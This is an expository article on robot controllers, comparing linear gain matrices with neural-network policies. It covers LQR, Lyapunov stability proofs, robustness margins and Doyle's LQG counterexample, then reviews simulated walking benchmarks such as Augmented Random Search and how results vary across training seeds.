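# Neural Network Controllers and Linear Controllers in Robotics: How They Compare and Why Learned Policies Are Hard to Certify

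## What linear and neural controllers are, and what certifying one means

A robot's controller is the rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands, usually many times a second. A linear controller multiplies the readings by a single matrix of numbers, called gains. In a neural controller, a neural network computes the commands, and training sets the network's internal numbers. Until 2017, most researchers who trained controllers by trial and error assumed that walking and running needed a neural network. Then, in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained a matrix of gains that made a simulated humanoid walk with a score of 6,440, close to the 6,482 of a published neural network. A year later, in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained a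 matrix that averaged more than 11,500 on the same task, the highest score published at the time. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) had counted the humanoid task among the hardest control problems that learning methods could then solve.

The result matters for more than comparing performance, because control engineers have long known how to prove properties of a matrix of gains but have much more trouble doing so for a neural network.

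### One joint under control

In a robot's knee, a motor swings the shin. The knee's *state* is the set of numbers that, together with future forces, determines how it will move. Here, those numbers are the angle θ and the angular velocity ω. The *command* u is the torque requested from the motor. The *plant* is the physical system being controlled, here the shin, the motor, gravity and whatever the foot is touching. If we ignore gravity and friction, the plant obeys J·dω/dt = u, where J is the shin's moment of inertia.

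The controller reads the state and commands a torque, which moves the shin and changes the next reading. This is *feedback*, which the Caltech page for Åström and Murray's control textbook defines as two or more dynamical systems connected so that each influences the other. The plant and controller together form the *closed loop*, and most of the difficulty in judging a controller comes from this loop. A slightly wrong command changes the next state, which changes the next command, and the error can die out or grow. An engineer also has to judge the gains together with the plant, because gains that bring a light shin smoothly to rest can leave a heavy one swinging.

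The *observation* is what the sensors deliver, and it may not contain the full state. For example, an encoder on the knee measures the angle, so the velocity has to come from comparing successive readings. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) built versions of simple tasks that withheld velocities, or added sensor noise and a delay between command and effect. Networks with a memory of past readings could find better solutions to these tasks, though they were harder to train. Rajeswaran and colleagues note that for most of the standard simulated robots, the observation amounts to the full state in relative coordinates.

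### Three ways to design a controller from knowledge of the plant

A *PD controller* (proportional-derivative) pushes in proportion to an error and to its rate of change. For a knee with a fixed target angle θ*, it is

u = k_p(θ* − θ) − k_d·ω.

If k_p is 20, k_d is 2, and the knee is 0.1 radians short of its target and moving towards it at 0.5 radians per second, the first term contributes 2 newton-metres towards the target. The second term subtracts 1 to slow the joint, so the motor applies 1. With the brackets multiplied out, the rule is a row of gains, (−k_p, −k_d), times the state (θ, ω), plus the constant k_p·θ*. So a PD controller is a small linear controller of the general form u = Kx + b, where x is the state or observation.

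Somebody still has to choose the gains. The *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR, computes them from a model. It assumes a linear plant, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and a running cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu, in which Q sets the price of being away from the target and R the price of effort. The gains that minimise the total cost are K = −R⁻¹BᵀS, where the matrix S solves the algebraic Riccati equation

SA + AᵀS − SBR⁻¹BᵀS + Q = 0.

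For the frictionless knee with J = 1, and weights of one on squared angle error, squared velocity and squared torque, the optimal controller is a PD controller with k_p = 1 and k_d = √3, about 1.7. Reducing the torque weight to 0.01 raises the gains to 10 and about 11. Real robots are not linear, so the designer first makes a linear approximation of the robot's equations near one posture. DFKI's *Linear Quadratic Regulator (LQR)*, documentation from a German robotics laboratory, does this for a double pendulum balanced upright. Course notes from the University of Washington describe LQR as one of the most effective and widely used methods in robotics.

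*Model-predictive control*, or MPC, uses the model while the robot is running. At every step, a computer plans the best sequence of commands over a short horizon, applies the first one, then discards the rest and plans again from the new state. The planner can account for limits, such as the motor's maximum torque, which plain LQR ignores. MPC needs a lot of computation at every step, and errors in the model make its plans worse.

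### The same robot with a matrix and with a network

The humanoid has 17 motorised hinges, so a command is a list of 17 torques. The observation has 348 entries in the current version of the task, according to the *Humanoid* documentation from Gymnasium, the software library where the task is maintained. Only 45 of them are positions and velocities of the torso and joints. The rest describe the masses, inertias and velocities of the body parts and the forces on them. Earlier versions had 376 entries, of which 28 were always zero.

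The linear law for this robot is u = Kx + b, where K has 17 rows and 376 columns. Mania and colleagues subtracted the running mean μ from each observation and divided by the running standard deviation before multiplying by a trained matrix M. Once training stops, the law is still linear, because the division becomes part of K and the subtraction becomes the constant b = −Kμ.

A network with two hidden layers computes the command in three stages:

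h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂)

u = W₃h₂ + b₃

Each stage is itself a matrix and a constant. The network is more than one big matrix because the function max(0, z), the *ReLU*, replaces each negative entry with zero. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced a widely used training method, had 256 ReLU units in each of two hidden layers, as did *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025). Salimans and colleagues trained smaller networks, with two layers of 64 units and a smooth S-shaped function, tanh, in place of the ReLU. *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks* (Wong, de Nobel and colleagues, 2024) lists both layouts alongside the linear one. With 376 inputs and 17 outputs, the sizes are as follows.

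| Controller for the humanoid | Weights | Constants | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, u = Kx + b | 6,392 | 17 | 6,409 |
| Network, two layers of 64 | 29,248 | 145 | 29,393 |
| Network, two layers of 256 | 166,144 | 529 | 166,673 |

The larger network has 26 times as many parameters as the matrix, not counting a second output layer that Soft Actor-Critic uses to set the amount of random exploration. It is still tiny for a neural network, and it is awkward to reason about because of its structure rather than its size. For any given observation, some ReLU units are active and the others output zero. As long as that pattern holds, the network is an ordinary linear law, u = K′x + b′, with K′ = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. When the robot moves far enough to switch a unit on or off, K′ changes. A ReLU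 network is therefore a large collection of linear controllers with a rule for switching between them, and a proof about it has to cover the switching.

The term "linear" also needs a small qualification, because motors have a maximum torque and the commands on any real machine flatten out at that limit. Wong and colleagues build this into their linear policies by passing the output through a tanh. The robot's behavior follows the matrix near its target but may not during a violent recovery.

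### Learning a controller from its score

*Reinforcement learning* finds a controller without equations for the plant, at least in the model-free form that all these walking experiments used. Learning researchers call the rule a *policy* where control engineers say control law; Shkurti, in *CSC2626 Imitation Learning for Robotics*, puts both names on the same symbol. The designer writes a *reward*, a number for each time step that is higher when the robot does what the designer wants. An *episode* is one trial run, from a starting state to a time limit or a fall. Training then searches for the parameters θ (from here on the policy's numbers, no longer the knee's angle) that maximise the expected total reward,

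max over θ of E[r(π_θ, ξ)],

where π_θ is the policy with those parameters, r is its total reward over an episode, and ξ stands for everything random in the trial, such as the exact starting posture.

The search can be very simple. In basic random search, which Mania and colleagues refined, the program draws a random matrix and runs two episodes, one with a little of the matrix added to the gains and one with the same amount subtracted. It then shifts the gains towards whichever version scored higher, and repeats this with many random matrices. Policy-gradient methods, which are more common for networks, put the randomness into the commands and make the commands that turned out well more likely. Both methods depend on chance, so changing the *seed*, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, can produce a robot that walks differently or hardly at all.

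The humanoid's scores are hard to interpret without knowing how the reward is calculated. In Gymnasium's current version, each step adds 5 points for staying up, plus 1.25 times the forward speed in metres per second, minus small penalties for effort and hard impacts. The episode stops when the torso's height leaves the range of one to two metres, or after 1,000 steps, which is 15 seconds. As Mania and colleagues point out, a humanoid that stands still for the whole episode collects almost 5,000 points. If the weights were the same in 2017, a score of 6,440 corresponds to a little over 1 metre per second, a walking pace, and a score of 11,500 corresponds to more than 5 metres per second, a fast run for a person.

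Training optimizes only this score. If the designer cares about how the robot responds to a shove but no episode includes one, the score doesn't measure that response.

### Simulators and the trouble with the ground

Almost all of this training happens in a physics simulator, because thousands of falls would break a real humanoid. The simulator takes the current state and the commanded torques, computes the forces, advances the state by a few milliseconds and repeats. MuJoCo, short for "multi-joint dynamics with contact", simulates the humanoid. Duan and colleagues chose it for their walking tasks because it modelled contacts better than the simpler two-dimensional simulator they used elsewhere.

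The equations for rigid limbs swinging through the air are well known, but contact is hard to model. Recht, who co-wrote the random-search work, explained in his 2018 blog series *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning* that the model changes whenever part of the robot touches something solid, because a new force appears. The floor exerts no force on a foot one millimetre above it, but a moment later the foot may be carrying the robot's whole weight, and its downward speed has dropped to zero almost at once. Whether the foot then grips or slides depends on friction, which is difficult to measure and varies from floor to floor. In LQR, the A and B that describe a robot standing on one leg are wrong as soon as the other foot lands.

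MuJoCo gains speed by smoothing these jumps. Recht concluded that walking in simulation doesn't guarantee that a real robot will walk, and that even the best-scoring linear humanoid had a goofy gait that might not work in reality. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) goes further and suggests that the benchmarks mostly reward exploiting the simulator's approximations. This criticism applies equally to the scores of neural and linear controllers.

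### Testing, verification and approval

People who ask whether a controller can be "certified" may have any of three activities in mind.

*Testing* means running the controller and counting its failures. If engineers push a robot 1,000 times, with pushes drawn at random, and it never falls, they can claim with 95% confidence that it falls in fewer than about 0.3% of such pushes. The claim covers only pushes drawn in the same way, and a controller that passes may still fail under other conditions. For example, Rajeswaran and colleagues' simulated walker moved very well from the benchmark's usual upright start, but small disturbances outside that routine made it fall.

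*Verification* means proving mathematically that a model of the closed loop has a stated property. For the knee, the property might be that from every angle within half a radian of the target, and every speed below one radian per second, the joint comes to rest at the target without hitting its end stop. The proof covers all of these infinitely many starting states. A *certificate* is a mathematical object that establishes the property. A common one is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every path of the closed loop. When control researchers call a neural controller "certified", they usually mean that it has a proof of this kind. Because the proof is about the model, it may not apply to the real machine if, for example, the motor is slower than the one in the equations.

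*Approval* is a decision by a regulator or an independent assessor to accept the system for a particular use, based on documents, test records, design rules and sometimes mathematical proofs. In regulated industries, "certification" normally means this decision. An assessor can refuse approval even when there is a proof.

Someone choosing a controller for a physical machine must therefore ask whether a neural network is needed and, if it is, whether it can be trusted, by test, by proof or by an assessor's judgement. The question of need comes first because, if a linear controller is good enough, the engineer can use methods of proof that have been in service for decades. Rajeswaran and colleagues thought the benchmark tasks too limited to show which kind of controller is best, and asked only that nobody adopt a complicated one without comparing it side by side with a simple one. Wong and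 colleagues later found that linear policies matched networks on some of the simulated robots and performed much worse on others.

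## Proving that a linear controller is stable

The smallest robot on which an engineer can carry such a proof from start to finish is a pole balanced upright on a motorised hinge. It is also a rough model of a standing robot, which topples about its ankles in much the same way. Here θ is the pole's lean from upright and ω = θ' is its angular velocity. Gravity tips the pole further over in proportion to sin θ. For small leans sin θ is nearly θ (at 10 degrees they differ by half a per cent), so the linearised plant is

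θ'' = θ + u.

The units are chosen to remove the constants. One unit of torque would hold the pole horizontal, and for a one-metre pole with its weight at the top, one unit of time is 0.32 seconds. Without a motor the pole falls. The controller will be u = −3θ − 2ω, a PD controller with k_p = 3 and k_d = 2. Substituting it gives θ'' = −2θ − 2ω, or dx/dt = Ax with x = (θ, ω) and

A = [[0, 1], [−2, −2]].

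The eigenvalues of A solve λ² + 2λ + 2 = 0, so they are −1 ± i. Because their real part is −1, every motion dies away like e^(−t), which proves that this model is stable. The imaginary part makes the pole sway as it recovers. Engineers usually want a Lyapunov function as well, because it remains useful after they add a torque limit or put sin θ back into the model.

### Solving for a Lyapunov function

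The obvious candidate, θ² + ω², doesn't work. If the pole leans at θ = 1 and is drifting back slowly at ω = −0.1, that sum is rising, because the pole picks up speed faster than it loses lean. So we look for a weighted version, V = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix. Along any path of the closed loop,

dV/dt = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x.

We are free to decide how fast V should fall. Asking for dV/dt = −(θ² + ω²) gives the *Lyapunov equation*, AᵀP + PA = −I, which for the pendulum is three linear equations in the three unknown entries of P:

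−4p₁₂ = −1

p₁₁ − 2p₁₂ − 2p₂₂ = 0

2p₁₂ − 4p₂₂ = −1

The solution is P = [[1.25, 0.25], [0.25, 0.375]]. This gives V = 1.25θ² + 0.5θω + 0.375ω², which equals 1.25(θ + 0.2ω)² + 0.325ω². This sum of squares is zero only when the pole is upright and still, and everywhere else V is positive and falling. V also can't level off above zero, because it is never more than 1.32 times θ² + ω² and so must at least halve in every 0.92 units of time. The proof doesn't depend on where the pole started, so it covers every starting state of the model, including unrealistic ones such as a lean of 100 radians.

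This method works for any stable linear system. *Underactuated Robotics*, Tedrake's MIT course notes (2024), states that if A is stable, the equation has a positive-definite solution P when any positive-definite matrix replaces I. For a nonlinear system, there may be no comparable way to find a V, which is the main reason linear controllers are easier to prove stable.

### Gain and phase margins

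The proof assumes that the motor delivers exactly the torque requested. Suppose that it delivers g times as much. The closed loop becomes θ'' = −(3g − 1)θ − 2gω, with characteristic equation

λ² + 2gλ + (3g − 1) = 0.

Both roots have negative real parts exactly when both coefficients are positive, so the loop is stable for every g above 1/3. This range is the *gain margin*. The controller can still hold the pole up if the motor loses half its strength (g = 0.5), but not if it loses 70 per cent (g = 0.3).

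The *phase margin* is the smallest added lag in the feedback signal, measured in degrees of a cycle, that makes the loop unstable. For the pendulum it is 53 degrees, which corresponds to a delay of about 0.15 seconds with the one-metre pole. The upper gain margin is infinite only if the loop has no delay.

Aviation regulators have long required such margins. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes the American military specification for flight controls, which says the margins allow for modelling errors, manufacturing tolerances, wear, and calibration mistakes during maintenance. According to Stein (2003), who worked on flight controls at Honeywell, the usual margins are 45 degrees of phase and a factor of two in gain. These are not always attainable. The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was so unstable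 at low speed that flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. Stein calculated that its sensors, computers and flexible fuselage limited its phase margin to about 35 degrees. Several design teams failed to find an acceptable controller, and the aircraft flew only because the specification was relaxed for it.

A single Lyapunov function can prove stability for a range of plants. With the P found above, V keeps falling for any g between 0.68 and 9. This range is narrower than the true margin, but the proof holds even if g changes from moment to moment, for example as a motor heats up. Tedrake calls such a V a common Lyapunov function. For a linear plant with uncertain entries, an efficient optimisation program can search for one, although a plant can be robustly stable without a quadratic one.

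### What LQR guarantees

We picked the gains 3 and 2 by hand. With weights of one on squared lean, squared velocity and squared torque, LQR sets both gains to 2.41. The gain margin then runs from 0.41 to infinity, and the phase margin is 65.5 degrees. LQR guarantees a gain margin of at least 1/2 to infinity and a phase margin of at least 60 degrees, provided that the controller measures the full state.

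The gain result takes one line. The matrix S from the Riccati equation supplies a Lyapunov function, V = xᵀSx. If the motors deliver g times the command u, the Riccati equation reduces its rate of change to

dV/dt = −xᵀQx − (2g − 1)uᵀRu.

With positive-definite Q, this is negative for every g of at least 1/2. For a single motor, the phase result comes from an inequality that Kalman published in 1964. Plot the loop's response to each frequency as a point in the complex plane. The point −1 is where an oscillation would sustain itself, and an LQR loop never comes within a distance of one from it. When the response has size one, this leaves at least the angle of an equilateral triangle, 60 degrees. (The hand-tuned pendulum has only 53, so no choice of LQR weights could have produced it.)

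Lehtomaki and colleagues showed that the guarantee holds for many motors at once, each with its own error, if the matrix R that penalizes effort is diagonal. With other choices of R, the margin can be almost zero. They also showed why checking one motor at a time, as the military specification required, can mislead. In their example, two motors drive two coupled states, and each loop on its own tolerates any increase in gain. But if the coupling is strong (50 in their units), adding slightly more than 8 per cent of one command to the other, with the sign reversed, makes the system unstable. A humanoid with 17 motors has 272 such paths from one command to another.

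These guarantees also require the controller to act continuously. A digital controller acts at intervals, and its margins approach the LQR figures only as the time between actions shrinks.

### Doyle's counterexample

Full state measurement is the condition real robots most often fail to meet, so anything the sensors don't measure, such as a joint's velocity, has to be estimated. The standard estimator for a linear plant with random disturbances is the Kalman filter, which runs a model alongside the real plant and corrects the model's state when its predicted readings differ from the actual ones. Combining this estimate with LQR gains gives the *linear quadratic Gaussian*, or LQG, controller, which is optimal for that plant. The filter has good margins as an estimator and LQR has good margins as a controller, so engineers had reason to hope that the combination would have good margins too.

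Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled the matter in two pages, with an abstract that reads in full "There are none." The counterexample has two states and one sensor:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w is a random disturbance of strength σ, v is sensor noise of strength one, and the cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Both controller gains equal f = 2 + √(4 + q), and both filter gains equal d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the motor delivers m times the requested command, the last coefficient of the closed loop's characteristic polynomial is 1 − (m − 1)fd. Stability requires this coefficient to be positive, so m must stay below 1 + 1/(fd), a limit that approaches 1 as q or σ grows.

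| q and σ | f and d | Motor surplus that destabilises the loop, state estimated | Motor strength needed, state measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | 5.6% | above 47% |
| 60 | 10 | 1% | above 20% |
| 9,600 | 100 | 0.01% | above 2% |

A motor that is too strong by any amount does no harm when the state is measured, but when the state is estimated, the design in the bottom row fails if the motor is one part in ten thousand too strong. It fails because the filter's internal model still assumes m = 1, so its estimate goes wrong as soon as the real motor differs. Lehtomaki and colleagues proved that the LQR margins would survive if the filter's model changed along with the plant, but the model doesn't update when the motor changes unexpectedly.

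In Doyle's example, raising q or σ makes the design less robust, although practitioners often raised them in the belief that this made a design more robust. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a discrete-time version of the example that tolerates a gain increase of only 0.07 per cent and a phase shift of only 0.07 degrees. Milder cases occur in practice. Lehtomaki and colleagues plotted a published design with a phase margin under 10 degrees, and warned that such controllers can look quite reasonable when one watches them run.

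For many plants, the designer can restore the margins by designing the filter for much more noise at the motor than really exists. As this assumed noise grows, the margins at the motor approach those of LQR. The method fails for plants with unstable zeros, which usually move the wrong way at first when pushed. For some plants, no controller is robust at all. Learning the controller from data doesn't remove the difficulty either. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, proved a lower bound on how far a linear controller learned from a fixed set of recordings must fall short of the best one. The shortfall is large when small errors in the model greatly worsen performance and the recordings contain little information about the parameters that matter. On variants of Doyle's plant, any algorithm needs a great deal of data to get close to the best controller.

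So a linear controller can be very fragile. Its advantage is that an engineer can compute how fragile it is before switching on the machine, which is why Doyle advised checking the margins of every LQG design.

### When the motor reaches its limit

Return to the pendulum with its state fully measured, and let the motor supply at most 0.5 units of torque. At rest and leaning by θ, the pole feels a gravitational torque of sin θ, which reaches 0.5 at 30 degrees. Beyond that angle the pole falls whatever the controller commands, and a neural network could do no better. (A pole free to turn full circle could swing up again from below, but a robot would have hit the floor.)

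The proof of stability from every starting state therefore no longer holds. Stein treats it as a basic fact that unstable plants with bounded control can only be stable locally. For the linear pendulum, the sum of the lean and the velocity, s = θ + ω, changes at the rate s + u, so once s passes 0.5, the motor can slow its growth but not reverse it.

We can still use the Lyapunov function to prove stability for starting states near upright. The clipped loop and the linear loop are identical while the command stays within the limit, so we need a set of states where this holds and which the pole can't leave. In the linear loop V only falls, so a pole that starts inside an ellipse V ≤ c stays there. The largest command on such an ellipse is √(13.23c), which reaches the limit of 0.5 when c is about 0.019. That ellipse includes leans of up to 7.0 degrees for a pole at rest, and up to 7.6 degrees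 for one already moving back towards upright. Within it, θ and sin θ differ by less than 0.3 per cent of θ, far too little to stop V from falling, so the proof also holds for the pendulum with true gravity.

The engineer has not yet proved stability for leans between 7 and 30 degrees, but this does not mean the controller fails there. Clipping temporarily reduces the gain, and V falls for any g above 0.68, so a larger ellipse, reaching about 11 degrees, is also safe. In the linear model, the clipped controller recovers a pole at rest from any lean under 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees. We can check this by following the paths by hand because there are only two states. The check becomes hard with many states, and no algorithm can decide stability for every clipped linear system.

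Actuator limits have caused serious trouble. Lehtomaki and colleagues trace part of their research to the depth controller for the Trident submarine, whose closed loop became unstable when one of its two actuators reached its limit. Limits on speed are as dangerous as limits on force. In Stein's simulations of the X-29, the aircraft responded linearly to small commands until its control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and a very slightly larger command then made it diverge. A prototype of the Saab Gripen, another unstable aircraft, crashed on landing in 1989, and press reports cited by Stein blamed the way the control laws behaved when the surfaces reached their rate limits.

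### Why the proof does not extend to walking

Tedrake remarks that most robots are not globally stable, and that people aren't either if someone pushes them hard enough. The practical aim is therefore to prove a region of attraction. One linearises the equations at a posture, takes the LQR cost xᵀSx as a candidate Lyapunov function V, and finds the largest c for which V still falls everywhere inside V ≤ c under the nonlinear equations. If those equations are polynomial, an optimiser can check this over the whole region without sampling.

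Much of the linear theory still holds if the nonlinearity is small. In *Policy gradient converges to the globally optimal policy for nearly linear-quadratic regulators*, Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024) studied a linear plant with an added nonlinear term that changes only gently with the state. They proved that a learning method started from the LQR solution still reaches the best controller of its class. The result doesn't cover ground contact, because contact forces jump suddenly.

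A linear policy on a walking robot comes with no proof of stability, because the theorems assume that the whole closed loop is linear. The policy only multiplies the observation by a matrix, but the robot's equations of motion change at every footfall. Grizzle, Chevallereau and colleagues (2010) call models of two-legged robots hybrid because they combine smooth motion with abrupt switches. A separate proof for each contact phase wouldn't be enough, since switching between stable phases can make the whole system unstable. For example, a lightly damped joint might be on a spring that has stiffness 4 whenever the joint moves towards its target and 1 whenever it moves away. Either stiffness alone would bring the joint to rest, but the switching nearly doubles the swing each time the joint passes its target.

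Walking also has no resting state to return to. *Underactuated Robotics* explains that stability is more naturally defined here for a cycle, meaning that a disturbed robot settles back into the same repeating gait. Freidovich, Shiriaev and Manchester linearised a model of a three-link walker along an entire gait, keeping only deviations away from the cycle, and used this to design a controller that provably returns the model to that gait. The proof holds for small deviations from one gait and doesn't by itself show how hard a shove the walker can take.

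An engineer could apply a similar analysis to a trained matrix or a trained network, since a ReLU network is linear around almost any given state. For a robot standing still, with the 45 positions and velocities in the humanoid's observation as its state, the Lyapunov equation amounts to 1,035 linear equations, which a laptop solves in a fraction of a second for either controller. Enlarging the region where the proof holds is harder for the network. The matrix has the same gains everywhere until a motor reaches its limit, so the engineer only has to bound the robot's own nonlinearity. For the network, the proof also has to cover the switching between gains as the state changes.

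## Trying a linear policy first: the simulated walking benchmarks

A matrix of gains is much easier to analyse than a network, so an engineer has good reason to find out early whether a matrix is enough. Until 2017 hardly anyone who trained simulated robots to walk tried this. Rajeswaran and colleagues pointed out that the recent methods that solved the standard tasks all used networks with several layers, and inferred a widespread belief that movements like running required them. In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted their paper, one reviewer likewise wrote that the field generally believed deep networks were necessary for such tasks and linear policies were not expressive enough.

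The standard tasks came from OpenAI's Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, and six of its simulated robots are relevant here. Swimmer is a chain of links in a thick fluid, Hopper has one leg, and Ant has four. HalfCheetah and Walker2d are two-legged runners that can move only in a vertical plane, and the sixth is a humanoid. Each robot's score depends mainly on how fast it moves forward. For most of these robots, a linear policy is a small matrix. The observation and command sizes in *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper* (2026) imply 33 gains for Hopper, 102 each for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and 6,392 for the humanoid.

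### Linear policies against published networks

Rajeswaran and colleagues trained their matrices with a *natural policy gradient*. Like other policy-gradient methods, it explores by adding random noise to the commands. An ordinary gradient step can change the robot's behavior enormously or hardly at all, depending on which gains it moves. The natural gradient therefore fixes how much each update may change the probabilities of the commands:

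θ ← θ + √(δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) · F⁻¹g

Here g is the estimated gradient, F (the Fisher matrix) measures how sensitive the command probabilities are to each parameter, and δ is the step size, 0.05 on every task. The networks used for comparison were trained with TRPO, a closely related method, so most of the difference in scores should come from the controllers.

They also tried a slightly richer policy. It first computes several hundred features of the observation,

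yᵢ = sin(Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ/ν + φᵢ),

with random numbers P and φ that never change and a fixed scale ν, and then multiplies the features by a trained matrix. They called this an RBF policy, after the radial basis functions that such features approximate. It amounts to a two-layer network with a frozen first layer. Training it is about as simple as training a matrix, but its command is not a linear function of the state, so the stability proofs for linear controllers don't cover it.

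| Task | Linear | RBF | Network (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The linear policy beat the network only on Swimmer. It came within 1 per cent of the network on Hopper and the humanoid, and fell 6 to 14 per cent short on the other three tasks. The RBF policy beat the network on every task except Ant. These scores were measured with exploration noise switched off. With the noise on, the linear policy's humanoid score drops to 5,873, and the RBF policy beats the published networks on three tasks instead of five. The network scores came from the Gym website, and the learning curves for the simple policies average only three seeds, so I would not read much into the smaller gaps.

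The linear policies also trained faster than the networks, by almost a factor of 20 according to Rajeswaran and colleagues, because they have so few parameters to update. To reach the same score, they needed fewer episodes than the networks on Swimmer, Ant and the humanoid, but between 1.4 and 2.6 times as many on the other tasks.

### Starting on the floor

In the standard tasks, every episode begins in nearly the same posture, and in most of them it ends as soon as the robot falls. A policy trained this way encounters few states outside its own gait, which is why small disturbances toppled the walker. Rajeswaran and colleagues made four of the tasks harder. Some episodes began with the walker lying face down, the swimmer and ant had to turn from random headings, and falls no longer ended the episode. They also made robots heavier or weaker, since a robot with enough power can solve most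 of the tasks easily.

On the rebuilt walker task, an RBF policy with 500 features scored best and a fully trained network came second. The linear policy could get up from the floor and move forward, but it learned a less efficient gait. This weakness had not been apparent on the standard task, which has a narrower range of starting states. The results did not show a need for a network with several trained layers, though the humanoid was not among the rebuilt tasks.

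They then pushed the hopper and walker for half a second along the direction of travel, turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees, and measured how far each robot still got. None of the policies had been trained with pushes. Training from varied starting states was important for the best results, and the RBF policy resisted disturbances better than the linear one. If a linear policy fails when the robot is pushed, training it from more varied states is therefore worth trying before concluding that a network is needed.

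### Augmented Random Search, line by line

The other simplification was in the training method. In *evolution strategies*, Salimans and colleagues replaced the policy gradient with random search over a network's weights. Using 1,440 processors in parallel, they trained the humanoid to walk in 10 minutes. The method could run on so many processors because each had to send the others only one number per episode, its score. Every processor had the random seeds in advance and could reconstruct the others' random changes. The method also works well for long episodes because it draws one random change to the weights for the whole episode. A policy gradient adds fresh noise to every command, so the uncertainty in its estimate grows with the number of steps.

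Their humanoid controller was still a large network. *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 166,144 parameters, which matches the layout with two layers of 256 units, not the 64-unit layout they used on easier robots. Mania and colleagues put the two simplifications together and searched at random for a matrix. Their method, Augmented Random Search or ARS, starts with all gains M at zero and repeats five steps:

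1. Draw N random matrices δ₁, …, δ_N of the same shape as M, with every entry from a standard normal distribution.
2. For each δₖ, run one episode with the gains M + νδₖ and one with M − νδₖ, where ν is a small number, and record the total rewards rₖ⁺ and rₖ⁻.
3. Rank the random matrices by the better of their two rewards, and keep the best b.
4. Update the gains, M ← M + (α/(bσ_R)) Σ (rₖ⁺ − rₖ⁻)δₖ, where the sum runs over the b matrices kept, σ_R is the standard deviation of their 2b rewards, and α sets the step size.
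5. Update the running mean and standard deviation of each entry of the observation, which the next round uses to normalise what the policy sees.

Without steps 3 and 5 and the division by σ_R, the method is basic random search, which is at least 50 years old. The division matters because rewards become more erratic as the robot improves. Once the humanoid is running well, a small change in the gains can make it fall early and lose thousands of points. Without the division, the updates at round 300 would have been a thousand times larger than at the start. If b is 1, σ_R is half the difference between the two rewards, so the gains move by 2αδ towards the better side whether the rewards differ by ten points or a thousand.

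Normalising the observations puts their entries on a common scale. Without it, if one entry varies between 90 and 100 and another between −1 and 1, the same change in gain alters the command far more when applied to the first. Mania and colleagues could not train a linear policy for the humanoid without this step. Keeping only the best random matrices helped most on Walker2d, where it cut the episodes needed from 89,600 to 24,000, and on Ant, where it cut them from 60,533 to 20,800.

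Mania and colleagues also changed the reward. Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and the humanoid all earn a bonus at every step for not falling, and ARS kept finding policies that collected it by standing still for 1,000 steps. They suspect that the bonus was meant to help noisy policies, which can't stand still. They subtracted it during training and restored it for the final scores. This was a sensible fix, but it used knowledge of the task. They also took the competing scores from earlier papers without retraining those networks with the bonus removed.

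The next table gives the average number of episodes needed to reach a set score. For ARS, it shows the best of the versions tested.

| Task | Score to reach | Linear, ARS | Linear, natural gradient | Network, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 100 | 1,450 | never reached |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
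| Ant | 3,580 | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

Rajeswaran and colleagues had used a threshold of 5,280 for the humanoid. Mania and colleagues raised it to 6,000 because 5,280 was barely above the score for standing still. Reaching 6,000 took a median of 21 minutes on one machine with 48 processors, or 16 hours of processor time, compared with 240 hours for evolution strategies. The best linear policies scored 11,600 on the humanoid and 11,389 on Walker2d, both far above any score they had found in the literature.

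Random search is still an inefficient way to find gains when a linear model is adequate. Mania and colleagues also tested ARS on an LQR problem with three states and unknown dynamics, in which an uncontrolled error grows by about 2.4 per cent per step. ARS needed orders of magnitude more data than estimating A and B from recorded data and then solving the Riccati equation.

### What three seeds can hide

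Since ARS was so cheap, Mania and colleagues could do something unusual for the time and repeat the training with 100 new seeds per task. It succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, except on Walker2d, where it succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. Some of the bad seeds would have come good with more training, but others had settled into a poor solution. Among the slow humanoids were some that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved along in a swirling motion. (Evolution strategies had also produced humanoids that walked sideways or backwards, which Salimans and colleagues counted as a sign of good exploration.)

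Most papers at the time reported three to five seeds. A method that works on 20 per cent of seeds, like ARS on Walker2d, has a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of at least one success in three seeds and a 0.8 per cent chance (0.2³) of three successes. A method that works on 70 per cent of seeds succeeds on all three only 34 per cent of the time. Even three successes out of three are weak evidence that a method is reliable, because they are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 37 per cent.

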